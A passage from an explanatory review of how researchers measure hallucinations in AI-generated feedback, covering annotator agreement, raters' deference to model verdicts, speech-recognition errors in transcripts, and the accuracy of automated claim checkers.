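2. **Decouple.** Separate words with concrete meanings from words that interpret. The concrete words ("customer", "plan", "dentist coverage") need an explicit mention or reference in the conversation. A descriptive word such as "specific" can rest on explicit or implied evidence, and the mention of a particular dentist is enough. "Chose" describes an action that reflects a preference. The customer never says "I choose this plan", but the request to go ahead with the change implies it.
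3. **Detach.** Set aside the meanings of the words and check only how the claim connects them. Here the question is whether the dentist was the reason for the choice. The customer mentions the dentist and then changes plan, which the annotators accept as implied evidence of a reason.

The claim is factual only if every piece of it is supported, which is the any-error rule applied within a single sentence.

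With this guideline, kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.58. The procedure helps because it turns a vague disagreement about a sentence into a specific one about a word or a connection. If one annotator accepts "chose" and the other rejects "for", they can see where they differ.

The annotators then met several times to discuss their labels. They could agree about a speaker's feeling when a specific remark expressed it. For example, they accepted that a customer was satisfied with a plan, because the customer had said "That's great news!" on hearing that it covered a certain doctor. They continued to disagree about two kinds of claim.

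Some disagreements were about *sentiment*. One customer was "concerned" about an insurance card that hadn't arrived, and the model claimed that the customer was frustrated. Some annotators thought the customer was only expressing concern, while others assumed that the concern had led to frustration.

The others were about *relations*, such as causes. For example, a model wrote that a customer had chosen a plan for its comprehensive coverage. Some annotators accepted this as the reason because the customer had said they were happy with the coverage. Others thought the customer had probably changed plans because of a move.

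Shin and colleagues left 31 claims about sentiment and 53 about relations out of their published test set. Five experts in linguistics and machine learning labelled the claims, and the final kappa was 0.82. The set has 410 pairs of a conversation and a claim, 345 factual and 65 non-factual. The conversations are synthetic because Cresta doesn't publish its clients' calls.

The researchers also tested 17 language models as judges on this set. OpenAI's o1, with a prompt based on the guideline, did best at detecting non-factual claims, the smaller class, with a mean F1 of 0.86 over ten runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are non-factual) with recall (the share of non-factual claims that the judge flags).

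The choice of class matters because 84% of the pairs are factual. A judge that called every claim factual would have an F1 of 0.91 for the factual class but 0 for the non-factual class, because it would find no errors. For non-factual claims, the o1 judge had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.83, so in a typical run it found about 54 of the 65 and wrongly flagged about 7 factual claims. This is a good result for a model from 2024, but it applies only to claims on which people had been able to agree.

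### What removing the disputed claims leaves out

The removal makes sense because if informed people can reasonably call a claim either factual or non-factual, a test can't count a model's answer as right or wrong. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues make a similar argument for testing models on "easy" cases, meaning lines that raters had picked out as clear examples of a teaching skill or of its absence. They argue that a model that fails on these cases isn't credible, but that easy cases alone don't provide a comprehensive test.

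On the easy lines, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 56% of the time. But when the researchers used each model's labels for all the lines, including the unclear ones, to estimate scores for whole discussions, the average correlation with the human scores was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy and correlation are different measures, but GPT-4o's large lead on the easy lines had almost no effect on the overall assessment.

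Removing disputed items also raises kappa, even though the remaining codes don't change. In the table of 100 comments above, deleting half of the 24 disputed comments would raise kappa from 0.50 to about 0.68. Shin and colleagues removed claims that, after discussion, they considered inherently ambiguous, which is more defensible than deleting disagreements automatically. Even so, the 0.82 describes agreement on the selected claims, and the 0.58 better indicates how well two annotators would agree when using the guideline on new, unselected claims.

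*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect hallucinations in summaries of novels. Its annotators reached kappas between 0.82 and 1.00 for different types of hallucination, with 1.00 for false claims about causes. The same caution applies here, because the test is designed to filter out ambiguous and overly subjective cases, so the kappa of 1.00 doesn't show that causes are easy to judge.

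Removing disputed claims can also change the apparent rate of hallucination. In the published set of customer calls, 65 of 410 claims (16%) are non-factual. With the 84 disputed claims included, the rate would be 13% if all counted as factual and 30% if none did. In feedback on teaching, the disputed share could be much larger. Wang and Demszky's teachers gave different faithfulness ratings to 25 of their 56 shared comments, so removing every disagreement would have excluded 45% of those comments.

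The disputed claims are also among the most important in feedback on people. A tutor needs to know whether a student was frustrated and whether a question helped the student find the answer, not just whether the word "eighths" occurred. Shin and colleagues kept many interpretive claims, such as those about the dentist and the satisfied customer, but they removed the ones with weak evidence, which people receiving feedback are most likely to object to.

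The two groups differ only slightly. The customer who wanted a particular dentist said so before changing plans, and the customer who was happy with the coverage also said so. Neither customer said "because". The annotators accepted the first cause but disagreed about the second, mainly because the second conversation contained another plausible explanation.

In the fractions session, a claim that the tutor's question about the size of the pieces led the student to eighths would probably pass the third step, because a direct answer follows the question. A claim that the student hesitated because the tutor had said "Not quite" is more doubtful, since the student might have been unsure of the arithmetic.

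Whether a rater counts the comment that the tutor ignored the student's frustration as hallucinated depends on how much evidence the rater requires for a feeling. Shin and colleagues prompt their model judges to look for "minimal implicit evidence" and to treat any sign of negative feeling as enough to support "annoyed". By that standard, a generous judge might accept the student's wrong answer and hesitant tone as signs of frustration. The standard is reasonable for a report that summarises hundreds of calls, where one overstated feeling has little effect, but it is too lenient for an accusation against a named tutor.

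### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Wang and Demszky remark that feedback to teachers may have no obvious "true" interpretation. If some interpretations have no single correct label, an evaluation can give them a special label or keep every rater's answer instead of excluding them.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces labels for summaries of documents such as news articles. A sentence is *Out-Dependent* if the document alone doesn't support it but the document and outside knowledge together do. For example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The article supports the summary only if the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. On average across the models studied, about 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent.

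Raters might also disagree about a comment that the student in the fractions session had added the numerators and the denominators. The transcript contains only the wrong answer, "Four twelfths", and a rater has to know some arithmetic to see how the student got it. A mathematics teacher might call the comment obvious, while a rater without a background in mathematics might call it unsupported. A separate label for such comments would show that the raters differ in knowledge, not in how carefully they read.

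Ding and colleagues use *Ambiguous* for sentences that have several readings with different labels. In one summary, a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. The annotator labels each reading and records all the labels.

Raters must write down two readings to label a case "ambiguous", so they can't use the label just to avoid a difficult decision. An earlier test set, FaithBench, had a "Questionable" label for cases where the answer may depend on whom you ask. Ding and colleagues criticise that label as too subjective to apply consistently.

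However, Ding and colleagues' "ambiguous" label doesn't fit the hardest claims in feedback on transcripts. "The student was frustrated" has only one reading, and raters disagree about it because they require different amounts of evidence. Under Ding and colleagues' definitions it would probably count as fabricated, since nothing in the transcript establishes it. An evaluation would need its own definition to use an ambiguous label for feelings and motives. For example, it could label a claim ambiguous if at least one line supports the interpretation and another explanation of that line is equally plausible.

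Keeping the distribution of ratings avoids this difficulty. If three of five raters find a claim supported, the record shows the three-to-two split. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) cites the linguist Barbara Plank as arguing that such variation is often natural and that researchers should model it instead of suppressing it.

Whether a claim is labeled as hallucinated depends partly on how the raters' judgments are combined, and the final label doesn't show which rule was used. Atasoy and colleagues describe two well-known sets of news summaries, each with three expert ratings. SummEval counts a summary as consistent with its article only if all three experts give it full marks, while QAGS-C requires two of the three experts to support each sentence. Suppose each expert has a one-in-three chance of rejecting a disputed claim, independently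 of the others. A rule that requires unanimous approval would mark the claim as hallucinated 70% of the time, and a majority rule would do so only 26% of the time.

A distribution of labels also has drawbacks. It requires several raters for each claim, and three raters can produce only four splits between yes and no. It also doesn't distinguish a careless error from a considered interpretation. Raters can reduce this problem by giving a line number and reason for each label. If a rater then notices a missed line and changes the label, the disagreement came from an error. If the raters who disagree have considered the same line and keep their labels, it is better to publish the split.

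### When reviewers see an AI's verdict first

All of these measures assume that raters judge independently, which they may not do if they see a model's verdict before giving their own. Scarlatos and colleagues hid GPT-4's labels from their annotators for this reason, but the coders in *Dean of LLM Tutors* could see a model's labels as they worked.

Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in the two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the original human label did not all agree. By design, the reviewers saw the original label, each model's verdict and reason, and any phrase it had marked as hallucinated. When both models contradicted the original label, the final decision matched theirs in 71% of cases for QAGS-C and 87% for SummEval.

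The models may often have been right. A marked phrase directs a reviewer to an error that earlier annotators could have missed. But the study had no comparison group that reviewed the same summaries without the models' verdicts, so it can't show whether reviewers agreed with the models because they saw better evidence or because they deferred to them. The rule for settling disputes also favoured the models' verdicts. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models. When both models' verdicts differed from the original label, one reviewer's agreement was enough to change it.

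The final decisions also supported the models more often when they reported a hallucination than when they reported none. The published percentages imply that the decision supported the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both reported a hallucination and the original label did not. It supported them in 27 of the 40 cases where both found no hallucination in a summary that people had labelled as hallucinated. This may be because a model can point to a suspicious phrase more easily than to the absence of errors.

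Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested deference more directly in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a controlled experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed the grade on a student's exercise, which had five answers, and were given a list of which were correct. The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10, and it was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system.

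The table gives the average distance between the teachers' final grades and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Error in the suggested grade | Source: a colleague | Source: AI | Effect of the AI label, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (95% interval −0.63 to 0.41) |

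Teachers corrected an unfairly harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The published increase of 22% is adjusted for differences such as the teachers' age and subject. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the study found no clear difference between the two sources.

The label had a modest effect compared with the errors that remained in every group. Even when the harsh grade came from a colleague and the correct answers were marked for them, teachers gave grades that were 1.38 points away from the fair grade on average. The suggested grade itself may have influenced them, whoever had given it, but the experiment can't measure that influence because every teacher saw a suggestion.

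The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but not among the others. Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between these groups are uncertain. They attribute much of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability, but this explanation is also uncertain because they report elsewhere that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and they asked about these beliefs only after the teachers had chosen their grades.

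The experiment concerned grades on written exercises, so it is only indirect evidence about comments on transcripts. If the same pattern holds for transcript comments, reviewers would be more likely to accept a false criticism of a tutor if an AI wrote it, but would treat false praise the same way whoever wrote it. Checking a comment against an hour-long transcript is also much harder than counting correct answers on a list, which could make reviewers either rely on the AI more or be more suspicious of it.

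*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Raters may therefore trust a model too much or too little depending on their profession and the task, so an evaluation of feedback can't correct for this bias by assuming that they trust it too much.

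A safer method is to have raters label each comment before they see the model's verdict and again afterward, and to keep both labels. Researchers can also plant some false verdicts to measure deference. In the fractions session, they could plant one verdict confirming the comment that the tutor supplied the common denominator, when the student did. They could plant another denying that the tutor praised the student's persistence, although the tutor said "You kept at it". The share of raters who change a correct label after seeing each false verdict would show how much they defer to the model, and whether they defer more when it is too harsh or too lenient.

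## What if the transcript itself is wrong or incomplete?

Two raters can agree that a comment matches the transcript and both be wrong about what happened in the session. Speech-recognition programs get words wrong, assign speech to the wrong speaker and sometimes add sentences that nobody said. Even a transcript that gets every word right leaves out tone and gesture.

### Four combinations

A comment's faithfulness (whether the transcript supports it) is separate from whether it is true of the session, so there are four possible combinations. Suppose the transcript of the fractions session wrongly assigns the student's line, "Eighths? So seven eighths," to the tutor.

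| Does the transcript support it? | Is it true of the session? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "The tutor praised the student's persistence." |
| Yes | No | "The tutor supplied the common denominator." |
| No | Yes | "The tutor pointed to the 8," when the tutor did |
| No | No | "The tutor explained what a denominator is." |

The comment about the common denominator would be a hallucination if the speaker label were correct, but it is faithful to the mislabeled transcript, so a rater who has only the transcript will approve it. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports a real error of this type, in which a program transcribed "upper right canine" as "upper left canine". A reader can spot "upper left K9", another error in the same study, but "upper left canine" looks normal. A note based on it would be faithful to the transcript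 but name the wrong tooth.

The remark about small type in Jia and colleagues' study belongs in the third row. It was true but had no support in the text the model received. The annotators labelled it an extrinsic hallucination, and gave the same label to a complaint that a report's screenshots were "not very large", because the model had received no images. They could decide this without knowing the size of the screenshots. A model that makes such remarks without evidence is guessing, and could make the same remark about a report with large, clear screenshots.

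### What a transcript leaves out

Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Youth Enter The Chat* that "Yeah" in a transcript can signal agreement or be a filler, and that often only the voice shows which. They used GPT-5.1 to label sentences from an eighth-grade mathematics class, then asked four of the students about the labels. The students agreed with most of the labels. However, when a boy called Diego said, "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason," the model labelled it as both a claim and a disagreement, but Diego later said he had only been guessing.

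A recording would not settle every such dispute. When the model labelled a girl's remark that math "pisses me off" as off-task, she objected that she had been talking about math. She and the researchers agreed on what she had said but disagreed about what "off-task" should mean.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Another student in the class, Carlos, rarely spoke but worked diligently on paper. If he says nothing in the transcript, a comment that he "did not engage with the problem" might seem well supported.

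In *I Code or AI Code* (2026), Fong, Xiang and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores for transcripts of 71 kindergarten observations in Hong Kong with trained people's scores for the videos. The scores used CLASS, the observation instrument that Wang and Demszky also used. On positive climate, which covers warmth between teachers and children, the people gave an average of 5.4 out of 7 and GPT-5 gave 4.3. Fong and colleagues think the people were probably responding to facial expressions and tone, though they don't rule out bias in the human scores.

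Missing visual information can't explain all the differences. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.41 for emotional support, where tone matters a lot, but only 0.20 for instructional support, which depends mostly on words. It was 0.12 for classroom organisation.

Transcripts can also attribute speech to the wrong person. Identifying speakers automatically is difficult in classrooms because turns are short, people talk over each other and the programs have had little training on children's speech, according to *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026). *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* reports trouble telling tutors from students in its transcripts, with no video, screenshots or chat messages to help. In medicine, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a clinician's question can be recorded as the patient's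 statement. Feedback on a tutor is especially vulnerable to this error because the speaker label determines who gets credit for an idea.

### When the model interprets "[inaudible]"

Transcribers write "[inaudible]" where they can't make out speech, but a language model can treat the marker as something that happened in the lesson. In preliminary tests, Wang and Demszky found that when a student's whole turn was "[inaudible]", ChatGPT commented that this "may make them feel ignored or unimportant". In another lesson, the transcript listed ice-cream flavours ("Fudge, banana, vanilla") followed by the marker, and ChatGPT took this to mean that the teacher was letting students interrupt and talk over each other.

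In response, Wang and Demszky kept only transcripts in which fewer than 10% of the students' contributions contained the marker. This made the test fairer to the model, but it means their results apply to fairly clear recordings. Fong and colleagues were even stricter, excluding 83% of their videos, mainly to get clear speech and classrooms with a single teacher. A school that used such a system on all its lessons could expect more errors than either study found.

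### How speech recognition invents text

Whisper, which transcribed Han and colleagues' tutoring sessions, has one part that processes the audio and another, the decoder, that writes the text. The decoder works like a language model, choosing each word based on the audio and the words it has already written. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the decoder still tends to produce fluent text when the audio contains little or no speech, because its training rewarded fluent text.

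Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied how two other speech recognisers lose their connection to the audio. Skipping the last audio-processing block changed the output for nearly every utterance, while skipping a middle one had little effect. They say this makes hallucination possible but does not fully explain it.

Published rates of hallucination by speech recognisers vary widely. Zolkepli played 42 clips of background room noise to Whisper large-v3, which produced words for 61.9% of them and some output, if only a full stop, for all of them. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version on real speech, with up to 1,000 clips from each setting. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people listen to business calls and mark where the output of seven recognisers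 matched nothing in the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that recent systems do far better on standard tests.

| Audio | Recogniser | Clips with hallucination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Whisper large-v3 | 0.3% | Atwany and colleagues |
| Medical conversations | Whisper large-v3 | 4.5% | Atwany and colleagues |
| Meetings | Whisper large-v3 | 10.1% | Atwany and colleagues |
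| Court proceedings | Whisper large-v3 | 15.4% | Atwany and colleagues |
| Business calls, hardest clips | Seven recognisers | 21.4–43.8% | Barański and colleagues |
| Standard English tests | Recent recognisers | 0.007–0.014% | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* |

The rates for business calls are high because Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. Atwany and colleagues' rates are approximate because they used GPT-4o mini to compare each output with a reference transcript. On a set of difficult cases, the model agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two humans.

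The quality of the recording clearly affects how often transcription fails. Zolkepli searched several collections for two obvious signs of failure, which were long runs of repeated words and words transcribed where a speech detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 2.94% of clips from meetings with distant microphones, 0.39% from conference calls and 0.01% from carefully read speech. Online tutoring with headsets is probably more like the conference calls, and a classroom with one microphone more like the meetings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises earlier research that found long pauses also increase the risk. A tutor who gives students time to think will produce many long pauses.

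The invented text is often short and ordinary. "Thank you", "okay", "good" and "yeah" were among the most common hallucinations in Barański and colleagues' data. An extra "good" may do no harm in a business call, but a language model could count it as praise in a tutoring transcript.

A transcript can have a low word error rate and still contain invented text. Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recogniser's accuracy, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in utterances with a rate as low as 6.25%.

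Recognisers that invent less can also leave out more. In Zolkepli's first comparison, the version of Whisper that invented the least on clips without speech recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Missing speech is a particular problem for claims that something did not happen. If the recogniser drops the tutor's question "Why?", the comment "The tutor never asked for a reason" will be faithful to the transcript but false.

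A better language model may not make up for errors in the transcript. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), speech recognition errors reduced the accuracy of different language models by similar amounts, and one wrong character could change the meaning of a question. Giving a model the audio directly recovered some of the lost information.

### Recognition errors in nursing notes

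In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination in what one language model wrote from transcripts of different quality. Nurses at a hospital in Taiwan dictate their observations in a mixture of Mandarin and English. Whisper transcribes the dictation, and GPT-4o sorts it into a note with four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The system has the same two stages as one that comments on recorded lessons, although it writes notes rather than feedback and only one person speaks.

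The test used 327 recordings, each with a human transcript. GPT-4o wrote notes from the human transcripts, from the output of ordinary Whisper, and from the output of a version tuned on nursing speech. Tuning reduced the recognition error rate from 44.79% to 6.67%. GPT-4o then split each note into claims and checked whether each claim was supported. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in each note, averaged over the notes.

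| Input to GPT-4o | Mean hallucination rate (95% interval) | Notes with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 2.35% (1.27–3.43%) | 28 (8.56%) |
| Tuned recognition | 2.51% (1.33–3.70%) | 26 (7.95%) |
| Untuned recognition | 8.98% (6.36–11.60%) | 65 (20%) |

Dividing the mean rate by the share of affected notes gives the average share of unsupported claims in those notes, which is about 27% with human transcripts, 32% with tuned recognition and 45% with untuned recognition. Untuned recognition therefore affected more notes and, on average, a larger part of each affected note. Because the notes are short, a single unsupported claim can be a large share of a note's claims. The difference between human transcripts and tuned recognition is too small to support a conclusion.

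According to the study's methods, GPT-4o checked the notes against the human transcript in all three conditions. If Whisper replaced one drug name with another and GPT-4o faithfully copied the wrong name, the note counted as hallucinated. The rise of 6.6 percentage points, to 8.98%, therefore measures the effect of poor speech recognition on the whole system, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o became less faithful to the text it received.

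In their discussion, Su and colleagues say instead that the check was meant to ensure that GPT-4o organised the recogniser's transcripts without altering, inferring or omitting facts. That would require comparing the notes with the recogniser's text. Of the three rates, only the 2.35% measures GPT-4o's faithfulness to its input, because in that condition the input and the reference were the same text.

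GPT-4o may also have invented more when the input was garbled, for example by guessing at a sentence that made no sense. A second check against the recogniser's text would separate recognition errors that GPT-4o passed on from claims it made up, which appear in neither text. It would also find claims that the human transcript supports but the recogniser's text doesn't, where GPT-4o guessed the right words.

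GPT-4o both wrote the notes and judged them, and Su and colleagues did not formally count its errors by hand. If it tends to miss its own mistakes, all three rates could be too low. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the rates because the same judge assessed all the notes.

### Transcript, recording or both?

An evaluation of feedback must state whether raters check it against the transcript, the recording or both. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), for example, followed a clear rule in *Lost in Speech*. They inserted false statements into news articles, converted the articles to speech and transcribed the speech. They labelled each text by comparing it with the original article, and kept that label even if the speech recogniser later got words wrong.

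The transcript is the right reference for comparing language models, because a model can't verify a speaker label. Raters should use the exact text that the model received, including any errors and "[inaudible]" markers. Checking feedback against a corrected version would mix the speech recogniser's errors with the model's, as in the nursing study. If the model received audio or video, the recording is also part of the source, so a comment on the tutor's tone may be well supported.

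When feedback can affect someone's pay or qualifications, the recording is a better reference than the transcript, because feedback that accurately repeats a transcription error still attributes to the tutor something they did not say. A human transcript cannot fully replace the recording, since Barański and colleagues' annotators often found mistakes in the reference transcripts supplied with the calls. Recordings can also be unclear, and an arbitrator who rechecked them marked 14% of the clips as inaudible. Audio also leaves out gestures, and neither audio nor video can fully show what a student meant.

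Checking each claim against both the transcript and the recording gives it two labels, which place it in one of the four combinations. This takes much longer than checking the transcript alone, so raters could check every claim against the transcript and only a random sample against the recording. The sample has to include claims that the transcript supports. If raters listen only when a comment looks doubtful, they will miss errors like crediting the tutor with the student's "Eighths".

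## Can a program check feedback against the transcript?

Checking every claim by hand takes too long for a school or call centre that generates feedback on every session, so researchers have written programs to check the claims. These programs catch many false statements, but they also flag accurate ones. The measured hallucination rate can vary several-fold depending on which language model the program uses and how its instructions are worded.

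### The usual steps

Most programs divide the job into four steps. The comments on the fractions session were that the tutor (a) praised the student's persistence, (b) supplied the common denominator, (c) ignored the student's frustration, and (d) should ask for an explanation next time. A program would handle them like this:

1. Split the feedback into claims. This gives four, because (c) makes two claims and the program sets aside (d), which is a suggestion.
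2. Find the lines of the transcript that bear on each claim. For (a) this is line 5, "You kept at it." For (b) it is lines 3 and 4, where the tutor asks about the size of the pieces and the student says "Eighths?"
3. Decide whether those lines support the claim. Line 5 supports (a), line 4 contradicts (b), and no line supports either part of (c).
4. Combine the results. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the number of supported claims by the total to get a faithfulness score, and subtracts this from 1 to get a hallucination score. One claim in four has support here, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.75.

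Two kinds of program can take the third step. An *entailment classifier* is a fairly small language model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Given a passage and a claim, it labels the claim as implied by the passage (supported), contradicted by it (an intrinsic hallucination), or neither (an extrinsic hallucination). A *model judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted with instructions for labeling claims. It costs more to run, but it can follow a definition of hallucination and give reasons for its labels.

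The judge in *HalluScan* may use general knowledge as well as the source. This makes it unsuitable for checking feedback on a session, because only the transcript can show what happened.

### Splitting claims and searching the transcript

A program can't label feedback correctly if it splits it into claims badly. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used fixed rules to split answers that language models had written from documents. The rules left "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as one claim, although the document supported only the second half. Labelling the whole claim either supported or unsupported would therefore be wrong about one half. Feedback such as "The tutor noticed the error and explained denominators" has the same problem, since the tutor in the fractions session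 noticed the error but didn't explain denominators.

Splitting a comment into claims that are too small can hide an error. Suppose a comment says that the tutor's praise led the student to the right answer, but in the transcript the praise came after the answer. A program could split the comment into two claims, that the tutor gave praise and that the student reached the right answer. The transcript supports both, so the program would miss the false claim that the praise led to the answer.

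Finding the relevant lines is harder in a long transcript. In *PublicHearingBR*, Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues (2024) worked with transcripts of 206 public hearings in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, which averaged about 18,000 words. They had ChatGPT list the participants in each hearing and the opinions each one expressed, which produced 4,238 opinions. These summarize what people said but don't assess how well they said it.

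To check an opinion, the program collected everything the named person had said and split it into five-sentence passages, each overlapping the next by one sentence. It converted the passages and the opinion into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picked the four passages closest to the opinion. A consultant from the Chamber read each opinion with its four passages and judged whether the opinion followed from them.

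The consultant found that 504 opinions, or 11.89%, did not. Fernandes and colleagues call this an upper bound, because support for some of these opinions may be elsewhere in the transcript. A speaker can also express an opinion by saying "I agree", which doesn't state what the opinion is.

Searching only the named person's speech can reveal when feedback credits them with someone else's opinion, as ChatGPT sometimes did, because the opinion won't be there. The search would also work for comment (b), since the tutor never says "eighths". But checking a claim about how a tutor responded to a student requires both speakers' lines.

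This kind of search works poorly for claims about manner and claims that something didn't happen. No particular line resembles "the tutor was patient", and four passages can't show that the tutor never asked for an explanation.

### How the instructions change the result

Fernandes and colleagues next replaced the consultant with four language models and gave each three prompts. The first prompt asked whether the opinion could be fully inferred from the passages. The third also required the model to quote supporting sentences and told it to answer no if in doubt. The table compares these two prompts, and its last column shows the hallucination rate that someone would report if they relied on the model alone.

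| Model and prompt | Hallucinations caught | Sound opinions flagged | Share of all opinions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first prompt | 64% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, third prompt | 92% | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, first prompt | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, third prompt | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, first prompt | 52% | 2% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, third prompt | 81% | 12% | 20% |
| Sabiá-3.1, first prompt | 49% | 2% | 7% |
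| Sabiá-3.1, third prompt | 59% | 3% | 9% |

Estimates of the hallucination rate in the same opinions thus range from 7% to 42%. GPT-4o with the first prompt comes very close to the consultant's figure of 12%, but only because the 165 hallucinations it missed nearly cancel out the 173 sound opinions it wrongly flagged. A third of its flags were wrong.

Stricter wording caught more hallucinations for every model but also raised more false alarms. The better prompt depends on the use. With the third prompt, GPT-4o passed 2,968 opinions, of which at most 1.5% were hallucinated, but it also rejected 812 sound ones. That tradeoff may suit a newspaper that can't print a false quotation.

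Fox and colleagues found something similar with judges of clinical notes. Rewording the prompt, combining several votes and having a program optimise the prompt all changed how readily the judges reported an omission, but none made them much better at telling notes with omissions from complete ones.

A judge's instructions also determine how much inference it allows. According to *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), clinicians readily accept paraphrase and inference in a medical note, while a model judge with strict instructions may reject them. A judge with the same instructions might reject comment (a), because the tutor in the fractions session never used the word "persistence".

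Detailed instructions can make judges more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much each clinical detail mattered without giving them a written rubric, the models agreed with a kappa of 0.18. Two models that used a rubric had a kappa of 0.66, though the second pair came from different developers and graded a larger set of details.

### Detectors for feedback on project reports

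Jia and colleagues tested an entailment classifier and a model judge on written feedback. They used 484 project reports from a graduate course in software development, each with an instructor's comments. The reports averaged 704 words.

They first built two systems to write feedback. One was BART, a small language model by today's standards, which they trained on 434 of the reports and the instructor's comments on them. The other was GPT-4, with five examples in its prompt. Both systems commented on the remaining 50 reports, and two people labelled each sentence.

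| System | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | All hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BART | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

BART more often contradicted the report, and Jia and colleagues suspect that it had picked up misleading patterns from the instructor's comments. GPT-4 more often added remarks that the report neither supported nor contradicted, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its lack of knowledge about the course. GPT-4's hallucinated share may make its feedback look better than it was, because GPT-4 tended to begin with an accurate but unhelpful summary of the report, which lowered that share.

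The test set for the detectors contains 250 comments, five written by BART on each of the 50 reports, with 1,430 sentences in total. About 29% of the sentences were hallucinated, and the two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.69. Since BART wrote all the sentences, the test doesn't show how well the detectors would work on GPT-4's feedback.

The entailment classifier was another version of BART, trained on general pairs of sentences. It received a whole report and one sentence of feedback, with no search for relevant passages. The model judge was GPT-3.5, with one example in its prompt. Jia and colleagues tested both before and after training them on some of the labelled sentences.

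They measured the results with *macro-F1*, which builds on the F1 score. For hallucinated sentences, F1 combines precision (how many of the flags are right) with recall (how many of the hallucinations the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One can also calculate F1 for the sound sentences. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. A detector that labelled every sentence as sound would have an F1 of 83 out of 100 for sound sentences and 0 for hallucinated ones, giving a macro-F1 of 41.5.

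| Detector | F1, sound sentences | F1, hallucinated sentences | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 76.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Entailment classifier, trained on feedback | 85.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on feedback | 86.9 | 57.2 | 72.1 |

Training raised each detector's macro-F1 by about 12 points, but even the best detector had an F1 of only 57.2 on hallucinated sentences. If 29% of the test sentences were hallucinated, as in the full set, the F1 scores imply that untrained GPT-3.5 caught about 61% of them, and about 41% of its flags were right. After training, it caught only about 46%, but 75% of its flags were right. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer false alarms.

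Suggestions are particularly hard for an entailment classifier to check. A report doesn't imply that its author should add a table of contents, so the classifier will find no support for this advice whether or not the report already has one. To check the advice, a program has to convert it into the claim it presupposes, that the report has no table of contents.

### Model judges of feedback

*Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of feedback on computer programs. The feedback came from GPT-3.5, which had responded to 150 requests for help from students in an introductory course. An experienced teacher found that 72 of the responses described at least one fault that did not exist in the student's code. GPT-4 judged that only 44 did. The kappa between the teacher and GPT-4 was 0.40.

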